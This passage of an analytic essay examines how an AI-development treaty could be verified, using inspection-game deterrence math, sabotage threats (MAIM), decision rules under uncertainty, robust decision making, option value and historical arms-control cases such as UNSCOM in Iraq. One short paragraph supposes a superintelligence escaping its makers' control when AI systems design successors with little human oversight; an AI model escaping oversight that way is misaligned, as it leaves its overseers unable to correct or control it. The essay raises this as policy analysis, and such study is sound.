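Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, says an inspector aims to deter illegal activity and, if that fails, to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability. If one violation could be decisive, the inspector has to detect the first one quickly.

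### Detection that comes too late

In the deterrence condition, P is the probability of detection that leads to the penalty. If a state learns of a covert project after the project has given its rival a decisive advantage, it can no longer impose much of a penalty. So if monitors have a 96% chance of finding a project eventually but only a 50% chance of finding it in time, P is roughly 50%.

This makes short training runs especially hard to detect in time. If monitors make a finding every six months on average while a run is under way, they would have an 81% chance of noticing a ten-month run in time, but only a 15% chance of noticing a one-month run. Any delay between finishing the model and being able to use it would help the monitors, as would traces left by building the cluster. Better algorithms make detection harder, since a run that needs a tenth of the computation also takes a tenth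 of the time on the same chips.

### What a state can do after detection

The size of C depends on what happens after monitors find a violation. Fred Iklé made this the central question of arms control, first at RAND and then in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection – What?" In his RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), he considered four possible consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political response, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

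Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé doubted the first two would be enough. International outrage fades quickly. Sanctions might worry a cautious violator, but an adventurous one could ignore them, and the injured country might not want to harm more important policies over something already done. Restoring the military balance would not deter much either, because the violator would gain if nobody noticed and be no worse off if somebody did. Iklé described this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". It makes C zero in the deterrence condition, so the necessary detection probability is 100%, however small the gain.

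So Iklé wanted the injured country to do more than restore the balance. He thought it should treat the violation as evidence of hostile intent, give up on negotiated restraint and rearm enough to leave the violator worse off in the long run. To make that threat believable, the country had to show in advance that it would accept a heavier defence burden and a more dangerous arms race. Iklé doubted that democracies would do so.

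Roberts objects to this pessimism mainly because it came before most arms control measures and institutions existed. Over the next forty years, the United States joined more than 30 arms control measures, many of them with standing bodies to handle complaints, and the UN Security Council took on a role in enforcing them. Governments also learned to target sanctions more precisely. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States with North Korea in the 1990s, credited sanctions with helping to persuade its leaders to deal.

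Later evidence favours Iklé's side of the argument, since North Korea tested a nuclear weapon five years after Roberts wrote. Roberts also recognised that states rarely join in punishing a violation that does not threaten them, and that allies often distrust American evidence. In the reference agreement, the two parties themselves would be the enforcers, and each could use its Security Council veto to block any collective penalty for its own violation.

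Leaving the agreement would also be a weak penalty. The reference agreement does not cap training, so a state that withdrew in response to cheating would gain some secrecy but no new freedom to train. If the agreement did cap training, withdrawal would let the injured state resume the race. That is still one of Iklé's restorative measures, and it would fail if the cheater had already built up a lead.

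### Threatening to sabotage the project

Inspectors cannot take back a finished model, so a penalty for building one has to come before it is finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose doing this through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect a state to sabotage a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence before it succeeds, and they want governments to turn that expectation into stable deterrence. The attacks would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and threats against other targets. Unlike mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, MAIM relies on preventive attacks rather than retaliation.

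In the deterrence condition, sabotaging the project lowers the chance that cheating brings any gain (deterrence by denial), while attacking other things the rival values raises C (deterrence by punishment). Denial requires monitors to find the project in time and sabotage to stop it. If monitors have a 90% chance of finding a project in time and sabotage then stops it half the time, the project still succeeds 55% of the time.

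David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably only delay a rival, and that a delay would not be enough to deter a government that expects to win world dominance. Engineers can restore the last good copy of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or has the programme destroyed. It may therefore as well try, which is Iklé's "tails we're even" again, with C at zero.

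Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even against a rival determined to continue. The rival would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, which would slow its research. If it kept going through several rounds of escalation, it would also reveal its intentions, and other states could justify stronger measures. They think today's projects are easy to damage, since frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, laboratory security is lax and the hardware supply chain is fragile.

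This reply is stronger against an open race than against a covert project, because a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips is a much smaller target than a frontier data centre and nobody can sabotage it before finding it. Only the reply's promise of stronger measures, which could mean war, raises C. The MIRI essay likewise argues that a MAIM threat powerful enough to outweigh a decisive gain would have to rely on punishment and would be far more dangerous.

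A harsher penalty also does more harm when it falls on an innocent state. Raising the penalty C from 4 to 400 cuts the detection probability needed to deter cheating for a gain of 100 from 96% to about 20%. But even at the IAEA's false-alarm rate of 1%, an innocent state would then face an average loss of 4, equal to the entire original penalty, and might sensibly refuse to sign. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), expects both false alarms and missed advances. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a new algorithm, as many people in Washington did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

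Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say that any race to superintelligence would have the same problem. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections, which would make the threat more precise. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs good information before it can threaten the right project. Intelligence agencies could supply some of that information, so the argument is not completely circular, but they would struggle most to get it for a project designed to stay hidden.

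The threat also depends on beliefs. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, which assume the United States is in the lead. The claims are that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that China would then be willing to attack, and that the United States would back down. Delaney gives them probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, which together imply a roughly 25% chance that attacks and threats would delay AI development by at least six months.

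Delaney's first claim concerns the same dispute over decisive advantage, this time from the victim's side. A government that doubts a hidden project could be decisive has little reason to risk a war to stop it. Deterrence is therefore weakest when the cheat believes the project could be decisive and the victim does not, because the cheat expects a large gain and a mild response.

### Making the gain smaller

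A state can also reduce G, the gain from cheating. In the deterrence condition, cutting G from 100 to 10 lowers the necessary detection probability from 96% to 71%, just as raising the penalty from 4 to 40 would. Reducing the gain requires no threat of attack, and it does not make a false alarm any worse for an innocent state.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take this approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, drawing on measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to become resilient enough that a rival would gain less by reaching human-level AI first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Nuclear weapons may already provide some of this protection. Delaney points out that even a superintelligence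 might fail to disable every warhead, and dozens of surviving warheads could still deter its owner from trying to dominate other nuclear powers.

Resilience is easiest to build against attacks planners can foresee, such as cyberattacks on power grids, but the largest estimates of G come from people who expect superintelligence to invent weapons nobody has foreseen. Resilience also deters cheating only if the potential cheat knows about it and believes it would work.

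The danger that a superintelligence would escape its makers' control could reduce the gain further. If a government thinks it is as likely to lose control of the system as to profit from it, and counts losing control as a loss of 100, its expected gain is zero and it has no reason to cheat. Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger is greatest when AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, which is also how a small covert project would be most likely to catch up with larger rivals.

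## Three decision rules applied to one negotiation

A negotiator who knows the gain from cheating can use the deterrence condition to work out how likely detection must be. A negotiator who doesn't know the gain still has to propose a standard, and decision theorists have suggested several rules for making such choices. Two of them correspond to the worst-case standard and the expected-loss tolerance. A third, minimax regret, often leads to a standard somewhere between those two. The three rules are easiest to compare using a single set of numbers.

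### The losses

Suppose a negotiator for one party to the reference agreement can ask for a lax, medium or strict detection requirement. The lax requirement relies on declarations and satellites. The medium one adds chip tracking and some visits to large sites. The strict one also lets inspectors into small and military sites. Secret AI gains will turn out to be either ordinary, such as a few months' commercial lead, or decisive. The table gives invented losses for the negotiator's country.

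| Standard | Loss if secret gains are ordinary | Loss if secret gains are decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Lax | 1 | 60 |
| Medium | 5 | 25 |
| Strict | 20 | 21 |

Each loss combines the secrets inspectors might learn, the cost of monitoring, the chance that the other side refuses an agreement, and the harm from cheating that monitors miss. The loss under the lax standard is almost zero unless monitors miss a decisive project. Under the strict standard, monitors miss very little, so the loss is about the same whether or not secret gains would be decisive, and nearly all of it comes from intrusion and the risk that talks fail. The rival government would have its own table. The table here also treats the choice as final, which leaves out the chance to learn more and change course.

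### Preparing for the worst

Under the worst-case rule, the negotiator looks only at the largest loss in each row. These losses are 60, 25 and 21, so the negotiator chooses the strict standard.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule, usually called minimax, in 1950. Manski writes in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that Wald was concerned about having to specify probabilities before seeing any data. The rule is appealing for a treaty because two governments can apply it without agreeing on how likely a decisive project is.

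It also stops them from using what they do know about that likelihood. By choosing strict over medium, the negotiator loses 15 more if gains are ordinary and 4 less if they are decisive, and would make the same choice even if the chance of decisive gains were one in a million. Leonard Savage, another statistician, called the rule "ultrapessimistic". Manski points out that a doctor who followed it when choosing between treatments would ignore the results of clinical trials. Similarly, the negotiator would keep the strict standard despite years of evidence that AI progress was stalling, unless that evidence ruled out decisive gains altogether.

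The rule also depends on someone's judgment of what the worst case is, so two governments could both follow it and still want different standards. Khrushchev's worst case was a country full of spies. Suppose the negotiator adds a third possibility, in which inspectors steal the secrets of the country's best AI models, with losses of 2 under the lax standard, 12 under medium and 45 under strict. The largest losses are now 60 under lax, 25 under medium and 45 under strict, so the choice moves to medium.

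Even without spies, the strict terms are the safest choice only if the other side is likely to sign. If having no agreement would mean a loss of 80 when secret gains are decisive, an extra 7% chance that the strict terms make the talks fail raises their expected loss in that case from 21 to about 25, the same as for the medium terms.

### Weighting losses by probability

A negotiator who minimises expected loss multiplies each loss by its probability and adds the results. If p is the credence that secret gains are decisive, the expected losses are:

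- lax: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 60 = 1 + 59p
- medium: (1 − p) × 5 + p × 25 = 5 + 20p
- strict: (1 − p) × 20 + p × 21 = 20 + p

Lax and medium are equal when 39p = 4, so p is about 10%. Medium and strict are equal when 19p = 15, so p is about 79%. The negotiator should therefore choose lax below 10%, medium between 10% and 79%, and strict above 79%.

Savage gave the best-known justification for this approach in 1954, when he listed conditions that a consistent set of choices should meet and proved that anyone whose choices meet them acts as if maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, summarise the later research by saying that any rule that does not imply probabilities will sometimes break a condition one might expect of a rational choice. Expected loss also responds to evidence, since new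 findings change p.

But Savage's theorem shows only that a consistent person has some probabilities. It doesn't determine which ones, so two consistent people can differ. The two advisers whose estimates came to 1.5% and 22% would disagree here as well. The first would choose lax, with an expected loss of 1.9 against 5.3 for medium, and the second would choose medium, with 9.4 against 14 for lax. Averaging their estimates doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the choice then depends on the type of average. The ordinary average is just under 12%, which favours medium, while the geometric mean is just under 6%, which favours lax.

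One compromise is to agree on a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Anderson and Zachary describe a version of minimax in which planners consider every probability they find credible and choose the option with the smallest worst expected loss. With a range of 1.5% to 22%, they would choose the medium option. Every loss in the table rises with p, so only the top of the range affects the choice. In effect, the most worried adviser whom both sides find credible sets the standard.

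The thresholds may be more useful than any of these ways of combining estimates. Someone who estimates the probability at 15% and someone who estimates it at 70% disagree widely about the facts, but given these losses, both should ask for medium verification.

### Limiting regret

Savage also introduced minimax regret, in 1951. Regret is the difference between the loss a negotiator suffers and the smallest loss available in the same situation. The smallest loss is 1 if gains are ordinary and 21 if they are decisive. Subtracting each from the losses in its column gives the regrets below.

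| Standard | Regret if ordinary | Regret if decisive | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 0 | 39 | 39 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Strict | 19 | 0 | 19 |

The negotiator chooses medium, which is never more than 4 worse than the best choice in hindsight. Manski favours the rule because an option whose greatest regret is small is close to the best in every situation considered.

Regret also leaves out losses that the choice cannot affect. Suppose a trade war would add 50 to every loss in the ordinary column. The largest losses would be 60, 55 and 70, and the worst-case rule would switch from strict to medium, although the trade war has nothing to do with verification. The regrets would stay the same. Anderson and Zachary tested both rules on random tables with three options and two equally likely situations, with every loss drawn between 0 and 1. The average loss was 0.343 under the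 worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Choosing by expected loss would give 0.325, so on these tables minimax regret did almost as well without using the probabilities.

Britain's National Grid has used the rule as part of its yearly decisions about which parts of the electricity network to reinforce, partly because public bodies want a clear procedure that does not depend on disputed probabilities.

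The main weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose someone proposes that both countries dismantle all their large AI clusters. If secret gains are ordinary, this destroys a valuable industry for no benefit, a loss of 60. If they are decisive, it removes the danger, and the loss is only 1. The smallest loss in the decisive column is now 1, so the other options' regrets in that column grow.

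| Standard | Regret if ordinary | Regret if decisive | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 0 | 59 | 59 |
| Medium | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Strict | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Dismantle clusters | 59 | 0 | 59 |

The choice moves from medium to strict, although neither option has changed and nobody has chosen to dismantle the clusters. Strict is also an odd result because, with four options available, it doesn't have the smallest expected loss at any credence. Medium is better than strict below 79%, and dismantling is better than strict above 67%.

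Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in at least one situation, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding another option with suitable losses. A delegation that wanted the lax standard could exploit this by proposing an unmonitored joint AI programme with a gain of 39 if secret gains are ordinary and a loss of 62 if they are decisive. The greatest regrets would then be 40 for lax, 44 for medium, 59 for strict and 41 for the joint programme, so the rule would select lax. They also prove that a regret-based rule avoids menu dependence only if it amounts to minimising expected loss under some set of probabilities.

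Herman Chernoff made the basic objection in 1954, but Manski does not think it justifies dismissing the rule. Regret measures how far a choice falls short of the best possible outcome, so it can reasonably change when a better outcome becomes possible. That defence works for a planner with a fixed list of options, but in a negotiation each side can add options and has a reason to do so.

The damage from this failure is limited. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats the failure as well known and builds its own version of minimax regret on a weaker condition. Under that condition, adding an option that is never strictly best in any situation cannot move the choice from one existing option to another. A decoy therefore has to look like the best choice in at least one situation, and the other side can challenge that claim. Negotiators could also fix the list of options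 before estimating any losses, and exclude proposals that neither government would carry out.

### When one loss is enormous

In the original table, decisive gains add 59 to the loss under the lax standard, 20 under medium and 1 under strict. Someone who thinks a rival's superintelligence would mean permanent subjection, or might kill everyone, will find those additions far too small. If all three additions are 100 times larger, the expected-loss thresholds fall from 10% and 79% to about 0.1% and 0.8%. The adviser who gave a 1.5% chance and wanted the lax standard should then want the strict one. If the additions are a million times larger, strict is best whenever the chance of decisive gains exceeds about one in 1.3 million, and no forecaster can tell whether a probability that small is right.

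If a loss is large enough, expected loss therefore gives almost the same answer as worst-case reasoning. Anderson and Zachary show that extreme risk aversion also has this effect, because the worst scenario dominates the sum as long as its probability is not zero. Minimax regret is even more sensitive in this table. Doubling the additions is enough to move the choice to strict, because medium's greatest regret rises to 23 while strict's stays at 19.

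The same problem arises in Pascal's wager, where an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any doubt that God exists. One reply is to put a ceiling on losses so that probabilities matter again, since a country can lose its independence or its people only once. But someone who counts all the generations that might have lived will set the ceiling very high, and anyone who accepts a ceiling has to treat all catastrophes beyond it as equally bad.

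Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some floor, such as one in 10,000. A floor is arbitrary, and dividing up a risk can get round it. If each of 100 possible hidden sites has a one in 20,000 chance of producing a decisive project, each is below the floor, but together they give a chance of about 0.5%. Nor would a floor settle the dispute over AI, because even the more sceptical adviser gave 1.5%, which is too large a chance of losing a war to ignore.

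For a treaty, a better reply is that strictness can also lead to catastrophe. If strict terms cause the talks to fail, both countries may race without limits, and a false alarm under a strict regime could start a conflict. Suppose the lax standard carries a 3% chance of catastrophe, because monitors might miss a secret project, and the strict one carries a 4% chance, because the other side might refuse to sign. If catastrophe outweighs every other harm, the lax standard is better no matter how terrible the catastrophe would be. The same enormous loss appears on both sides of the comparison, so only the relative probabilities matter. Those probabilities still have to be estimated, but the size of the disaster is not enough to justify the strict standard.

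### Testing each option across many futures

All three rules start with a table of losses and produce a single choice. Robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, instead starts with the options and looks for the conditions in which each would fail. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it for "deep uncertainty", where the parties do not know or cannot agree on how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) says that AI regulators face the same kind of uncertainty.

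The participants first agree on their goals, options and main uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model of each option hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions, and use statistics to find which assumptions make an option succeed or fail. The participants compare the options, improve them and repeat the process. They need to agree on what someone would have to believe to choose one option over another, even if they still disagree about what will happen.

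The loss table is simple enough to do this by hand. We vary the credence in decisive gains and a multiplier on the losses they add, and count a standard as failing if its expected loss is more than 5 above the lowest of the three. Whether a standard fails depends only on the credence times the multiplier. Lax fails when that product is above 0.23, strict when it is below 0.53, and medium only when it is above 1.05. Medium would fail at about a 50% credence with a multiplier a little above 2, for example, or a 5% credence with a multiplier above 21. Two negotiators who disagree about both numbers might still agree that the product is below 1, in which case medium does not fail.

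McInerney, Lempert and Keller define robustness as giving up a little expected performance for much better results in the worst cases. At a 5% credence, choosing the medium standard over the lax one raises the expected loss from about 4 to 6 and cuts the largest loss from 60 to 25. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, studied a problem closer to AI takeoff, in which a town pollutes a lake without knowing how much pollution would cause a sudden and possibly irreversible collapse in water quality. Three definitions of robustness led to similar strategies. They concluded that a robust strategy may be better than an optimal one if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options, but the three standards in this negotiation may be too few.

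The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) applied these methods to the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people. The bureau manages the river's two largest reservoirs and needed new rules for sharing a shrinking flow. Hydrologists disagree on how likely any given amount of drying is, and the bureau says that earlier probability forecasts failed to convey the real danger and contributed to weak protection against drought. It therefore tested each set of rules in 400 possible futures, many of them drier than anything on record.

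One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet, ten feet above the lowest level at which its dam can generate power. Under the least protective rules, the lake stayed above 3,500 feet throughout 2027–2039 in only 4% of the futures. The share was 94% under the most protective rules, but those rules allowed much larger cuts in water deliveries. It was 58% under the bureau's preferred plan.

The bureau also worked out how dry the river would have to be for each plan to fail, and people can use those figures without agreeing on a forecast. Under the Supply Driven option, the lake would probably fall below the line within the next ten years if the flow averaged 12.5 million acre-feet a year or less. The average for 2016–2025 was 12.1 million, so a repeat of that decade would be enough. The preferred plan would fail at 10.1 million, about 15% below the driest decade on record.

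After four years of talks, the seven states that share the river still had not agreed on long-term rules. The Interior Department (2026) then issued a ten-year framework, with detailed rules for only 2027 and 2028. Lempert and colleagues report a better outcome in southern California, where the same approach helped a water agency win support for a flexible plan even from customers who doubted climate change. But a single agency was in charge there, and on the Colorado the federal government could decide when the states did not, whereas nobody could decide for the United States and China.

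No published study of this kind seems to exist for an AI treaty. Frelinger and Mueller also want measures that avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, but their strategy is not a formal test across many futures. Such a study would need a model, accepted by both governments, that links a detection requirement to the size of project it would miss and the lead that project could gain. River engineers have a tested simulation and flow records going back to 1906, but AI researchers still disagree about whether chip shortages would stop software from improving itself.

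The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as failure, such as a covert project gaining a lead of more than six months before monitors find it. Reaching such an agreement takes time even among partners. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes six training webinars, a public website where people could test their own rules for the river, and three to six meetings to set thresholds with experts on each of 17 subjects, from water deliveries to fish.

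The most sensitive inputs would be each government's estimates of how well it could hide a project and how well it could find one. Neither would disclose these, but each could run the shared model privately with its own estimates and tell the other only which standards failed and under what conditions.

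## When a mistake about strictness cannot be undone

Governments can revise a treaty, although the loss table treated the choice of a standard as final. The possibility of revision gives people who fear a decisive covert project a good argument for starting with a strict standard. The two countries can relax a standard that proves too strict, but if a lax one allows a hidden project to win a decisive advantage, the loser will have no chance to tighten it.

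Environmental economists have studied the same argument since the 1970s. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) applies it to pollution. A government that controls pollution and later learns that a lake was never near collapse can let the discharges resume, but if it waits and the lake collapses, controls may not bring the fish back.

### The value of keeping a choice open

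Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the formal result in 1974, as did Claude Henry. They considered a tract of land that its owner can develop or preserve in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and nobody will know the future value of the wild land until the second period. An owner who relies on today's average estimate of that value will undervalue preservation, because preserving the land now leaves the option to develop it later if its wild value turns out to be low.

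Economists call the difference option value, or quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where B₀ and B₁ are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, and E means the average over what the owner might learn. The first term is the average result of choosing after the news, and the second is the best average result of choosing before it. The difference is never negative, since an owner can always ignore the news. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk, so a government need not be timid to find the argument convincing. In a laboratory test by Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, people's choices strongly supported Henry's prediction that those who expect more information will commit themselves less today.

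Suppose a treaty runs for two periods, and both governments learn after the first whether secret AI gains are decisive. A government loses 10 in each period under a strict standard. It loses nothing under a lax standard if gains are ordinary, but if they are decisive, a lax standard in either period lets a covert project win, and the government permanently loses 100. The government thinks there is a 15% chance that gains are decisive.

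| Plan | Loss if ordinary | Loss if decisive | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax from the start | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| Strict in both periods | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Strict first, then decide | 10 | 20 | 11.5 |

If the government had to fix its plan in advance, it would choose the lax standard. But if it can decide again after the news, it should start with the strict standard, because there is an 85% chance that it can relax it after one period. The option value is 8.5, the difference between the last two rows. Expecting news lowers the minimum credence at which a strict start is best from 20% to about 11%.

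### Whether strict rules can be relaxed

The example assumes that the governments can end all the costs of strictness when they want to. In a text on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible too, as when a company buys equipment that has only one use. Fisher and Hanemann's method allows for this by comparing how useful later information would be after each choice. If strictness closes off more options than laxness does, the correction favours laxness.

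The loss of secrets is the clearest irreversible harm. Inspectors who have seen how a laboratory trains its models will still know how after the inspections end. Daley adds that a monitored state must consider what a rival's future AI systems could infer from the data the state hands over today, so a disclosure can become more harmful after the treaty expires. In the example, the strict start is better by 3.5, so a permanent loss of secrets worth more than 3.5 would reverse the choice.

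Strict demands can also end the talks, and governments may wait a long time for another chance. After 1963, it took 33 years for a comprehensive test ban to open for signature. Suppose that having no agreement causes a loss of 10 per period from extra racing, on top of the losses under a lax standard. If the talks never reopen, strict terms are worth demanding only if they add less than about 15 percentage points to the chance of failure. If the governments can return after one period, the limit rises to 26 points. But they may not control when talks can resume. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

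Even if both countries sign, strict rules may outlast their purpose. An inspection body acquires staff and a budget, and an official who recommends cutting it back will get the blame if a covert project turns up later. In the example, starting with lax rules is better if there is more than a 41% chance that strict rules would stay in force after good news.

If secret AI gains would not be decisive, that good news may also be hard to recognise. A project that won a decisive advantage would settle the question, but no comparable event would show that secret gains are ordinary. Another year without an intelligence explosion is only weak evidence that they are, especially if a treaty has been holding research back.

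### How monitoring can make a state less safe

States spend enormous sums on weapons when both sides could save money by agreeing to limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse to give inspectors enough access to prove compliance because the same access would help the other side attack them. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because enough access could allay that fear.

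In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm secretly while the other monitors it and can respond by attacking or building up its own forces. Monitoring must be good enough that the first state expects to be caught if it cheats. But it must not reveal so much that the second state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating exceeds the maximum the first state can safely allow, no agreement is possible. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both states can arm, as they could under the reference agreement.

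As in the deterrence condition, a larger gain from cheating raises the minimum amount of monitoring needed. A government that believes a hidden AI project would be decisive may therefore want more monitoring than its rival can safely allow.

Yet in the model, high stakes alone never prevent an agreement. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, even if cheating would quickly bring a decisive new weapon. This result assumes that enough access can make detection as certain as necessary, which nobody can yet promise for small, hidden AI clusters.

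How strict verification can be depends on what else inspectors would see. Plants that make nuclear material are large and few, but a state could turn that material into a weapon in smaller facilities at many military bases. Inspections to enforce a ban on building weapons would therefore expose far more secrets than inspections to enforce a ban on making the material. AI data centres are hard to inspect without exposing other secrets because, as Daley observes, the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking one training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

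### The inspections of Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations commission UNSCOM had to confirm that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had destroyed weapons on its own but, according to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, kept no documents to prove it. When Iraq revealed more about its past biological weapons in 1995, inspectors and American leaders became more convinced that it was hiding something.

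The sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam Hussein to open. His palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, also protected him. The United States was running a covert campaign to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq accused the United States of using UNSCOM as cover for spying. Washington denied this for years, but The Intercept (2015) reports that the accusation proved true. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, contends that the United States tried to use the commission in a 1996 coup attempt.

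American forces later captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discussed whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that he might be worried about his own safety. After the 2003 invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996.

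Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not threatened the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them and there would have been no war. The recordings and the pattern of obstruction support the claim about Iraq's refusal, but it is less certain that war would have been avoided. Iraqi leaders had come to think that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, and the United States, which was already trying to remove Saddam, might have found other grounds for war.

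Iraq could obstruct inspectors or stop admitting them, but it could not take back what they had already learned. The case also shows how hard it is to relax strict measures. Sanctions continued for about seven years after the weapons programmes stopped, partly because nobody outside Iraq could confirm that the programmes had ended. There was also still some reason for the sanctions, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once they were lifted.

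### Agreements that protected secrets

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in arms control between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count during construction, but not armies or aircraft, because those limits would have required inspectors. Britain opposed such inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Its navy minister feared inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and undermine France's faith in British protection.

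In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would expose stealth technology and industrial processes to Soviet spies. For the 1987 treaty, they designed a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged the monitoring good enough and the risk to their secrets small.

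These cases make it plausible that the trade-off often blocks agreements, but they are too few to show how often. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that arming the trade-off caused. Domestic politics is another explanation for failed agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block treaties at home mainly because monitoring strict enough to satisfy them is too intrusive for the other side.

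A neutral inspectorate could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether each state had complied. UNSCOM shows the risk of one side's intelligence service infiltrating such a body. For AI, Daley wants monitoring channels that let the inspected state check what they collect, keep and disclose, but regards their ability to withstand a hostile state as conjecture. The better these channels worked, the less a government would permanently lose by starting with a strict standard.

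### Precaution has risks too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised similar arguments in environmental law. In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires regulators to control an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because both regulation and inaction create risks. He argues that people think it gives them guidance only because they overlook some of those risks. They may focus on a terrible outcome and forget how unlikely it is, or ignore the side effects of preventing it.

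Someone who wants strict AI monitoring simply because a hidden project might be decisive could be making both mistakes. Caution is also a reason not to let a rival's spies into military data centres or drive the rival away from the talks.

Sunstein supports precaution in some cases. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, applies the economists' argument to law, advising regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm to buy an "option" to prevent it later. The article also supports special precautions against the worst case where an outcome could be catastrophic. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, still considers the worst-case rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but finds it attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

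The legal scholar Daniel Farber argues that the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, such as runaway AI, is often impossible to estimate, and that analysts who leave it out for that reason can seriously distort their results.

These replies justify giving permanent subjection more weight than several years of unpleasant inspections. Losing trade secrets would leave a country able to do most of what it could do before, which falling under another country's control would not. But the same reasoning gives extra weight to some dangers of inspection. If visits to data centres helped a rival plan a disabling attack, strict inspection could lead to the defeat it was meant to prevent.

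### When it is better to start strict

Starting lax looks especially dangerous in the two-period example because a decisive project always succeeds before the evidence arrives. Suppose instead that the project has a 50% chance of succeeding in the first period, and that the governments can otherwise tighten the standard in time to stop it. The average loss from starting lax falls from 15 to 8.25, which is less than the 11.5 from starting strict. With these numbers, a strict start is better only if the chance of early success is above 74%. If the permanent loss is 1,000 instead of 100, that threshold drops to about 7%. People who disagree about the stakes will therefore disagree about how long governments can safely wait to tighten the standard.

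The evidence also has to be reliable. In the original example, suppose the governments rely on a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether gains are ordinary or decisive. They will sometimes relax when they should not, or stay strict unnecessarily. The average loss from starting strict rises to 15.9, so the lax start is better again. At 90% reliability, the loss is 13.7 and the strict start is better.

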